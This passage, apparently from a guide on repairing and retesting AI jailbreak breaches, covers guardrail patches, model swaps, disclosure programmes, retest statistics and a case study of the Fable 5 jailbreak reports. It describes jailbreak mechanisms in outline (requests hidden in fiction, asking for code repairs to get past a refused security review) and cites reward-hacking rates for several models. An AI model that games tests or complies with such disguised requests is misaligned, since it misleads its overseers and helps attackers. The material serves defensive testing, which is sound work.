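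The revision mainly helps students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers in those fields need a different repair: user verification. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

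### Repairing the wrapper and filling gaps in the plan

In the earlier example, the hardware chain's system prompt included a copied sentence stating that every visitor had completed chemical safety training. Deleting the sentence repairs the main fault, but the chain should also find out how it got there, or the next update may copy it back.

Adding a sentence is less dependable than removing a harmful one. Google DeepMind tested several instructions meant to stop an assistant from following commands planted in outside material. A warning placed after the material worked much better than an explanation with examples placed before it. The researchers attribute the difference to position, although the two texts also differed in content. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which could interfere when a user wants to send their details to someone they trust.

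Attackers can also adapt to a new instruction. Google DeepMind tested eight defences, including these instructions, against three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks tailored to the defence succeeded at least as often as attacks designed without it. A business should therefore use software to enforce any rule that matters, so that enforcement does not depend on the model following an instruction. The chain's software can reject a malformed message before it reaches the model, and the permission system can require a person's approval before the assistant sends an email. Approvals slow legitimate work, so the chain should require them only for actions that could do real damage.

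User verification suits constraints that depend on who is asking. If the chain wants to give chemical advice only to employees, it needs to check staff accounts instead of having the model judge whether a visitor sounds like an employee. The Frontier Model Forum recommends making it difficult for one person to open several accounts, and notes that identity checks can conflict with privacy.

A specification gap requires a decision before any engineering. When recipes leave the chain's system by email and nobody has assigned a component to check outgoing messages, the chain has to choose one that has access to the full text and can block a message before it is sent. It could connect the existing output classifier to the email tool, or remove the assistant's ability to send free text. Either way, the plan should name an owner so that testers know whom to contact if the new safeguard fails.

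Three of Sangfor's six threats were subjects that nobody had trained the guardrail to cover. Ming and colleagues say that such gaps are found mainly through customers. One bank, for example, found that the guardrail allowed requests for help with gambling. Sangfor closed that gap by retraining the guardrail, but only after deciding that it should cover gambling.

### Swapping the model

A model swap can mean choosing a replacement, returning to an earlier version or sending some requests to a different model. Replacement looks attractive because models differ so much in how well they resist prompt injection. The rates quoted earlier come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, and range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks. iAfrica also reports 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Fakti's *Some AI Models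 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A business whose email assistant runs on Nemotron could probably reduce its risk a great deal by switching to one of the Gemini models.

The ranking of models changes with the test. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, so a developer's success with one model is a poor guide to how its others will perform. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it funds its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. It also evaluates models privately for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

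Buyers also need to compare models at the same number of attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Single-prompt results poorly predict how often attacks over several turns succeed. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-prompt attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but attacks over several turns succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% against GPT-5.4.

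A replacement model may have the same weakness as the old one. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks in a large public competition also worked on other models. A stronger model does not remove the risk either. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that each of 13 leading models was broken at least once in a total of more than 272,000 attacks.

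Returning to an earlier version makes sense if the breach began with an update. It is usually quick if the host still offers the old version, but it brings back every weakness repaired since that version. For example, going back one version of Sangfor's guardrail would lower its F1 on mathematical disguises from 97.00 to 68.67.

Routing leaves the stronger model in place for most requests. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 5 answers it instead, so a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Opus 5 can still comply with a harmful request, so routing is safe only if Opus 5's best answer would give an attacker little help. Any harmful request that the classifier misses still goes to Fable 5.

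None of these swaps repairs a wrapper fault. If the hardware chain replaces its model but leaves the false sentence about safety training in the system prompt, the new model may act on it too. A more cautious model might refuse anyway, making the problem appear solved, but the sentence would remain in the prompt and could cause the same breach after the next model update. Likewise, a bug in the login code that gives visitors employee status will do so whichever model is used.

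Replacing the model can weaken a guardrail that was working. Linear probes generally need retraining for each new model version, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A classifier that reads only text will keep running, but its operator chose the threshold by testing it on a particular mix of requests and answers. A new model may phrase dangerous answers differently or give harmless ones that the classifier mistakes for dangerous, so the operator has to check misses and false positives again before relying on the old threshold.

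### A guardrail patch over a model fault

Developers often patch the guardrail first because retraining a model can take much longer than retraining a classifier. For example, Anthropic widened Fable 5's cyber classifier after the jailbreak reports of June 2026. Ming and colleagues favour guardrails for such repairs because changing a model's weights is expensive, and because an attacker who overcomes the model's own training meets no second defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* argues against relying on filters alone, because new attacks can get past them and because they leave the underlying cause in place. In prompt injection, that cause is the model's confusion of trusted instructions with untrusted material.

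The two positions are compatible if the patch comes first and the model repair follows. A patch is reasonable when the breach is serious, the guardrail checks every route by which the answer can reach a user, and the patch stops reworded versions of the attack as well as the reported one. Someone also has to be responsible for the model repair and have a date for it.

Without that date, a patch can easily hide the fault. Once the guardrail blocks the attack, the attack's success rate against the whole system falls and the fault looks fixed, although the model would still comply. The fault may reappear when a host offers the same weights without the guardrail, when a verified customer gets looser settings, or when the operator relaxes the guardrail to reduce false positives. To track the fault, testers can disable the guardrail's blocking in a test environment and keep recording what the model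 writes.

A permanent guardrail is sometimes the right repair. The hardware chain's alternative plan uses a permissive model for employees and a classifier to protect the public. Under that plan, the model has not failed by answering, so the classifier does not hide a fault in the model.

A patch that blocks too much can drive away people who defend against attacks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into guardrails on leading US models while trying to analyse an attack on its own systems in July 2026. It turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attackers can switch too, and they have reason to, given the wide gaps between systems in FAR.AI's tests. A broad patch may therefore stop fewer attacks overall than the operator's own figures suggest.

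### Reporting a fault to someone who can repair it

When the deployer and the developer are different companies, the report should go to whoever can make the repair. If the hardware chain's system prompt caused the breach, the chain needs the report, but the developer may not. If the model failed, the developer needs the report, and the chain should get a copy so that it can add a temporary safeguard. An outside tester who cannot tell which part failed should inform both and list the components that the evidence does not rule out. The chain can then add its logs to the case and forward it to the host if the logs indicate a fault on the host's side.

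Researchers often have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them. Both companies run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and neither programme clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

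Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Either side can be right, depending on which component failed. Sangfor needed about 30 examples and a day to train its guardrail to recognise a new disguise, but a weakness in a model's training may well take months to fix. Even then, the developer needs a report of the jailbreak to start work and put a temporary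 guardrail in place.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to ordinary practice in software security. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

Non-disclosure agreements are useful because an attacker could use a published jailbreak before the developer repairs it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed waiting period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Gleave has a professional interest in the question because FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments.

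For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them and notify every affected developer at once. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

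The clearinghouse would notify developers and governments first, and the public would learn of a jailbreak only when disclosure was safe. A business like the hardware chain might so wait weeks to hear about a fault it could contain the same day by restricting a tool or switching off a feature. Deployers could instead receive a short private notice of which kind of use to restrict, without details that reveal the attack.

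## Testing again after the repair

The hardware chain has deleted the false sentence about safety training from its system prompt and retrained its output classifier on more recipes. The tester now has to re-probe, or test again, to find out whether visitors can still get a recipe and whether the changes caused new problems. This takes four sets of probes.

| Set | What a failure means |
|---|---|
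| The original probe | The repair never went live, was too weak, or changed the wrong component |
| New variants of the same mechanism | The repair covers the reported wording but not the weakness behind it |
| The full earlier probe set | If the old version passed the same probe, the repair may have weakened another defence |
| Harmless requests | The repaired system blocks too much |

The less often the original probe worked before the repair, the more replays are needed to show that the repair helped. The chain's probe succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. If nothing had changed, the chance of five failures in a row would be only about 1 in 3,000. A probe that used to work once in 50 attempts needs 149 replays without a success to show, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is now below 2%.

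Testers should rerun the earlier probe set on the old version when they run it on the new one. Many of those probes are in the set because they once succeeded, and some succeeded by chance. If 100 such probes each work 40% of the time, about 60 will fail on a second run even if nobody has repaired anything. Running both versions also shows which probes break only the new one. Even if breaches fall from 40 to 30, ten of the 30 could come from probes that had never worked before.

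The harmless requests should resemble the examples used in the repair. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces unnecessary refusals to cues in the safety training data that a model learns to associate with refusing. Some of these cues are harmless in themselves. A classifier could learn a similar association. So if the chain retrained its classifier on recipes hidden in fiction, the tester should include a novelist's question about how a shop stores paint.

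### Blocking the reported wording

A developer can block one piece of text without fixing the weakness it exploits. FAR.AI's team rewrote public jailbreaks for this reason. A high block rate, such as the 99% reported for one repair to Fable 5, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test probes differed from the original jailbreak.

The tester builds variants of the original jailbreak by keeping its mechanism and changing the rest, including the subject, language, length and format. If the original hid a request about one gas in a novel, a variant might hide it in a film script or ask about a different gas.

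The original probe is still worth sending, because some developers do not block even known wording. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and sent it unchanged to the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model had refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, but the old jailbreak had a 100% success rate. Rerunning old probes before release would have revealed this. Testing before release matters for open-weight models because a developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded.

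### How many clean probes are enough

Suppose none of the new variants succeeds. By the calculation used earlier for zero successes, the number of independent probes n needed to claim a breach rate below 1% with 95% confidence must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 probes without a breach. A claim of below 5% requires only 59 such probes, and a claim of below 0.1% requires 2,995. If the test plan allows one breach, the 1% claim requires 473 probes.

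A system whose true breach rate is below the 1% limit can easily fail this test. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 probes without a breach. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be about 0.07%. A failure therefore means only that the tester cannot yet claim the rate is below 1%, though it may be.

Grader errors further raise the number of probes needed. Timm and colleagues found that their automated graders missed 20 of 60 real breaches in biology. If a grader misses a third of breaches, the tester needs 448 probes with no reported breach to support the 1% claim, unless people read all the answers.

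Near-copies of one probe do not count as independent, because if one fails, the others probably will too. Survey statisticians use a correction for grouped data that gives a rough idea of the effective number of probes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of near-copies in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose a tester writes 30 distinct probes and rewords each until there are ten versions of it. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 probes are worth about 55 independent ones, and a clean result supports a claim of only about 5%. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 300 are worth 30, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. The tester has to estimate ρ from the old version's results, since a run with no breaches contains no information about it.

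As with FAR.AI's catalogue, the 1% applies only to the kinds of probe that the tester sampled.

### Keeping probes from the people making the repair

The people making the repair need some examples of the attack, but testers should withhold others. Otherwise the team can train the classifier on the test probes or adjust its threshold until it blocks them all, and a clean result will be little evidence that the repair stops new attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says the company evaluates the model's cyber safety training on data that does not overlap with the training set. Removing exact duplicates can still leave near-copies in both sets, so testers should keep each group of related probes in a single set.

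A withheld set loses its value with repeated use, even if the repair team never reads it. The team learns from each result whether the last change helped, and after enough rounds it may have fitted the repair to the test. Using new probes each time solves only part of the problem, because an inadequate repair can still pass by chance. If ten successive repairs all leave a true breach rate of 1%, and each is tested with 299 new probes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass without a breach. The tester should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed, and move used probes into the earlier set.

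FAR.AI faces the same problem with its leaderboard. It gave developers an unredacted report so they could fix the weaknesses, which makes the same variants less useful for the next test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI held some attacks back. FAR.AI can also draw new variants from its catalogue, although a developer who knows the building blocks can prepare for many of those too.

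Human red-teamers get better at breaking a particular system with practice, which can make a repaired version look worse than it is. They may also keep using techniques that worked before and miss a new weakness. A test manager can reduce both effects by including some red-teamers who have not seen the system, mixing sessions on the old and new versions, and not telling anyone which version they are attacking.

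### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of SpaceXAI's model shows why testers need to rerun the full earlier probe set. In biology, ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert's variants produced a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. A team that retested only biology would have missed the results in the other domains.

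The result cannot show which component improved, because the weights and the guardrails may both have changed. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first release of a new model family and says that the company may add filters for biological and chemical weapons at run time.

Some evidence points to a filter. When Timm and colleagues sent biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5's API blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything. It blocked 39% of chemistry requests and few or none in the other domains. But they report no such figures for Grok 4.3, which may have had the same filter, and a filter that stops plain requests may miss disguised ones. A better test would be to send the ten old biology variants to Grok 4.5 and count how many the API blocks and how many the model refuses.

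Differences in the tests probably matter less. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5 and limited its answers to 8,192 tokens instead of 30,000. The higher limit gave Grok 4.5 more room for harmful detail, so it cannot easily explain the fall in biology. It is also unlikely to explain much of the increase elsewhere, because the lower limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers.

The graders are a more serious source of doubt. If they missed a third of biology breaches for every variant, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. They found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so they cannot have missed that many for every variant there. However, the team checked the graders against human labels for Grok 4.3 but not for Grok 4.5. If the phrasing of the newer model's answers differs, the graders may miss more breaches.

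Jailbreaks can also still produce harmful answers when none of them counts as universal. A variant whose success rate fell from 76% to 70% would drop out of the count but still work on most requests. The comparison supports only the conclusion that the expert's variants no longer reached FAR.AI's threshold in biology and that any improvement did not extend to the other domains.

The developer, xAI, reports a much more favourable result from its own test, in which Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should refuse when tested with a broad, regularly updated set of jailbreaks. This rate and FAR.AI's count of 385 expert-built universal jailbreaks measure different things, but a suite with many attacks like FAR.AI's would probably have produced a higher rate. xAI also says it treats the remaining failures as cases to monitor and patch. If it patches them one by one, the score on that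 suite will improve whether or not the patches work on new attacks.

### How much to repeat after each change

Running every probe after every small edit would be expensive. What testers can safely skip depends on which component changed.

| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail update | The original probe, variants and harmless requests on the live system, and saved texts from the earlier set on the guardrail alone | The model has not changed, so many of its old answers are still usable |
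| New system prompt | All four sets, with a sample of the earlier probes for a small edit | One sentence can weaken refusals or cause new ones |
| Added tool | All four sets with the tool on, plus new probes for planted instructions and forbidden actions | Earlier probes do not cover the new route |
| Fine-tuning | All four sets, with guardrails on and again with their blocking off | Guardrails can hide a loss of refusals |
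| Model swap | All four sets, plain harmful requests, and a new check of the guardrail's errors | The model's weaknesses and style of answer may both differ |

The saved texts contain no answers to reuse for requests that the old input classifier blocked, because the model never answered them. If the updated classifier lets such a request through, the tester has to send it to the live system.

A new system prompt needs more testing than the size of the edit suggests. In 2025, SplxAI, a company that sells AI security testing, found that Grok 4 showed almost no resistance in a baseline test. With a system prompt meant to strengthen its defences, the model scored between 93.6 and 100 on the company's three measures. SplxAI has a commercial interest in these results, but they agree with the earlier evidence that a system prompt can substantially change refusals.

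Cisco recommends that organisations publish success rates by type of attack for every model release, and hold back a deployment if results get worse for the top three attack procedures or content types. It also recommends manual review of any model whose success rates on single prompts and conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Separate figures help because an improvement in one category can hide a decline in another. However, the rule for holding back a deployment needs a margin, since success rates in many categories will rise slightly by chance even when nothing has changed.

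### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, so a business that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals has reason to test refusals again. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two small open models after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss was smaller than after training on harmful material.

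Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that Guan and colleagues traced the effect in 2025 to a few unusual examples in the harmless data, while others blamed aggressive training settings. The paper itself proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs the model towards refusal. Until researchers settle the question, inspecting the training data cannot replace testing the model.

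A fine-tuned model may still recognise harmful requests that it no longer refuses, as *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found in models that process sound. Asking a model whether a request is harmful therefore doesn't show whether it will refuse the request, and testers can find that out only by sending it. In FAR.AI's study, where the testers did no fine-tuning, Grok 4.5 labelled 359 of the 360 test requests as harmful or blocked the question, yet many jailbreaks still got it to comply.

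### Systems that change during testing

A developer or host can update a system without changing its name. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 on disguised hazardous tasks and routine research, and found that the latest version it tested did significantly better than earlier versions under the same name. If an update like that arrives partway through a test, the average score combines results from two versions and doesn't accurately describe either.

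Testers can detect such changes by sending a small fixed set of probes at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. The set should include harmful requests that the system almost always refuses, harmless ones it almost always answers, and a few with less stable results. If the answers change by more than their usual variation, testers should separate the results from before and after the change and restart the count of clean probes.

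The LatchBio tests also suggest that an attribution can go out of date. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model, whereas Grok 4.5's API had blocked most of FAR.AI's plain biology requests. LatchBio and FAR.AI used different tasks, so this difference does not prove that SpaceXAI moved the defence from one component to another. It is still a reason to check again after every major update which component is responsible.

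LatchBio ranks models by a weighted sum of the rates at which they refuse hazardous tasks and complete routine ones. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both. A combined score can rise while one of the rates falls, so testers should compare each rate before and after a repair.

The final test also has to use the configuration that will go live. OpenAI says its launch configuration of GPT-5.5 blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final repair because the version it received had a configuration problem, and the successful retest of known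 jailbreaks does not replace that verification.

### When to stop and when to reopen the attribution

Testers should set the conditions for closing a finding before they see the results. The hardware chain could close its finding when all of these are true:

1. The original probe fails in a fixed number of replays.
2. At least 299 independent, withheld variants produce no breach.
3. No category in the earlier probe set gets worse by more than an agreed margin.
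4. Refusals of harmless requests stay below an agreed limit.
5. The logs and replays confirm that the repaired components made the difference.

Changing the plan after a breach weakens the evidence. Suppose a tester plans to send 299 probes, finds one breach, and then extends the test to 473 probes because a test of that size permits one breach. A system with a true breach rate of 1% would have about a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, instead of 5%. A tester who wants the option to extend has to include it in the original calculation.

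A sampling tool such as AISI's optstop can show when a tester has enough data, but not whether to close the finding. If a precise estimate shows that 5% of probes still succeed after the repair, the tester can stop sampling, but the repair needs more work.

The tester can check the attribution by restoring the old component in a test environment. If the chain puts the false sentence back into its system prompt, the model should start writing recipes again, even if the new classifier now blocks them. If the model still refuses, something else has changed, perhaps the model itself. The chain should then reconsider the attribution, because deleting the sentence may not have been what stopped the breach.

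Testers should reopen the attribution if the original probe still works after the logs confirm that the repair is live. If a new variant succeeds through the same component, the attribution may be right and the repair too narrow. A variant that succeeds because of a different component needs its own finding. Two failed repairs to the same component are a good reason to repeat the replays before trying a third.

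For some systems, no affordable repair will stop every attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The owner of such a system can set a minimum expert time for a successful attack and close the finding with the remaining risk on record. A faster attack would reopen the finding.

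## A worked case: the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak reports of June 2026

Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator and researchers at Amazon each claimed that the model had been jailbroken. The US government then restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide for almost three weeks. The two reports concern different safeguards, so they need to be attributed separately. Much of the evidence is private.

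Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) supply most of the timeline. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Within days | Pliny claims a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its own findings |
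| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

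The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered the requests these classifiers flagged. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber classifiers, and Anthropic released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

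A jailbreak that reliably got past Fable 5's cyber classifiers could give any customer something close to Mythos 5, which is far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic notes that its launch evaluations of the classifiers on cyber tasks did not include any attempt to evade them.

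### Pliny's claim

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was several screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. Leaking the prompt broke no constraint, since Anthropic says it does not try to prevent such leaks and publishes its system prompts itself.

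Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the rest was not a jailbreak either. In its view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models but does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

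This definition excludes failures of the model itself, although Anthropic lists safety training among Fable 5's safeguards. If that training should have made the model refuse a request and Pliny talked it into answering, the model failed, even if a classifier would have stopped something worse. But a refusal followed by an answer does not prove that the model failed. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and an answer containing only textbook facts may not break any constraint. Pliny would then have graded the result incorrectly.

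The classifiers also may not have covered everything Pliny asked about. They cover cybersecurity and chemistry, and when Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in July, its API blocked all their plain requests about explosives. But Anthropic's list of new classifier subjects does not include psychological manipulation. The model's own refusals may have been the main defence on that subject, so working classifiers would not have made much difference.

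Some screenshots may show replies from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifier flags. If so, the classifier worked in those cases. SecurityWeek's article does not identify the system that wrote the outputs.

The public evidence provisionally points to a possible model failure, probably of low severity, and shows no sign of a guardrail failure. An investigator would need Pliny's full transcripts and Anthropic's records of which model answered each request to confirm this. Anthropic deletes almost all such records after 30 days, so these may be gone.

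### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report does not appear to be public. The most detailed account of it is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report, and she believes she is the only outside expert to have read it.

By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned the output by hand into scripts that test whether a patch works.

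Anthropic's first description was milder than its second. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, because testing a patch often means trying to trigger the flaw it fixes. "Previously known" does not fit the planted flaws, unless the demonstration left them out.

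Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ only in Fable 5's additional safeguards, which offers a way to attribute the breach. Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Mythos 5 accepted the same request, the refusal came from those safeguards. In that case, the request for repairs got past them, and the breach was a guardrail failure. Anthropic now describes the technique as a way of bypassing the safeguards, and it responded by retraining a classifier. On 12 June, however, its officials told the administration that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios.

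Moussouris denies that there was any bypass. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a model should help them. On that view, the classifier wrongly blocked the original review, and the later answer was correct.

Part of this disagreement comes from a gap in the rules. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so a rule that allows repairs but restricts searches for flaws contradicts itself when the flaw is unknown. The list of permitted and blocked uses that Anthropic published after the episode allows customers to fix flaws that are simple or already identified, but it does not clearly cover a request to repair code that contains a difficult flaw nobody has noticed.

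### Whether the result lay within the safety margin

Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. As evidence, it reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

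The comparison supports Anthropic's position on the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's list treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. The list treats exploit development as high-risk, and its exception for what other models can do covers only finding flaws. On a literal reading of the list, the classifier should have blocked the demonstration. Anthropic could reply that a script for testing a patch is not a usable exploit, and its description of a minor jailbreak does allow for some ambiguously harmful behaviour. Outsiders would need to see the code to judge whether that reply holds.

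The comparison also cannot show what the technique might have achieved on harder targets. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, so weaker models may have matched Fable 5 because the task was easy, as in the Log4Shell example. A better test would use the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and Opus 4.8 usually cannot, with Fable 5's original classifiers running. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic's post does not describe a test of this kind.

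A severity rating would depend heavily on the same comparison. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale if it provided no capability gain. Even a small gain would make the other axes count, and Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris considered the jailbreak easy.

### The government's reasons

The administration was mainly concerned about the cyber abilities behind the guardrails. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei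 refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

Officials applied the order only to Anthropic. One of them told Axios this was because no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access, but had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

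Caution was reasonable because a first report seldom shows how far a technique can go, and outside testers had already made progress on Fable 5. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said on 12 June that no tester had yet found one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argues that if Fable's safeguards are easy to break, the model could pose risks that would justify government intervention if they came from another technology.

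Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full abilities. Neither Moussouris's account nor Anthropic's describes anything that powerful. The other companies may have had findings that these two accounts don't cover, but Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. A short pause to investigate would have been easier to justify than the claim that Amazon had opened up the model's full abilities.

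The government may also have had a reason unrelated to the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If that suspicion did influence the decision, the problem was access control, which retraining a classifier would not have fixed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on lifting the controls, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to "diversion risks". The term means the risk that a technology reaches people who should not have it, so it could describe either concern.

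The two sides also disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. The source at Anthropic said that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and Anthropic says the written order contained no specifics either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

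### The case against the order

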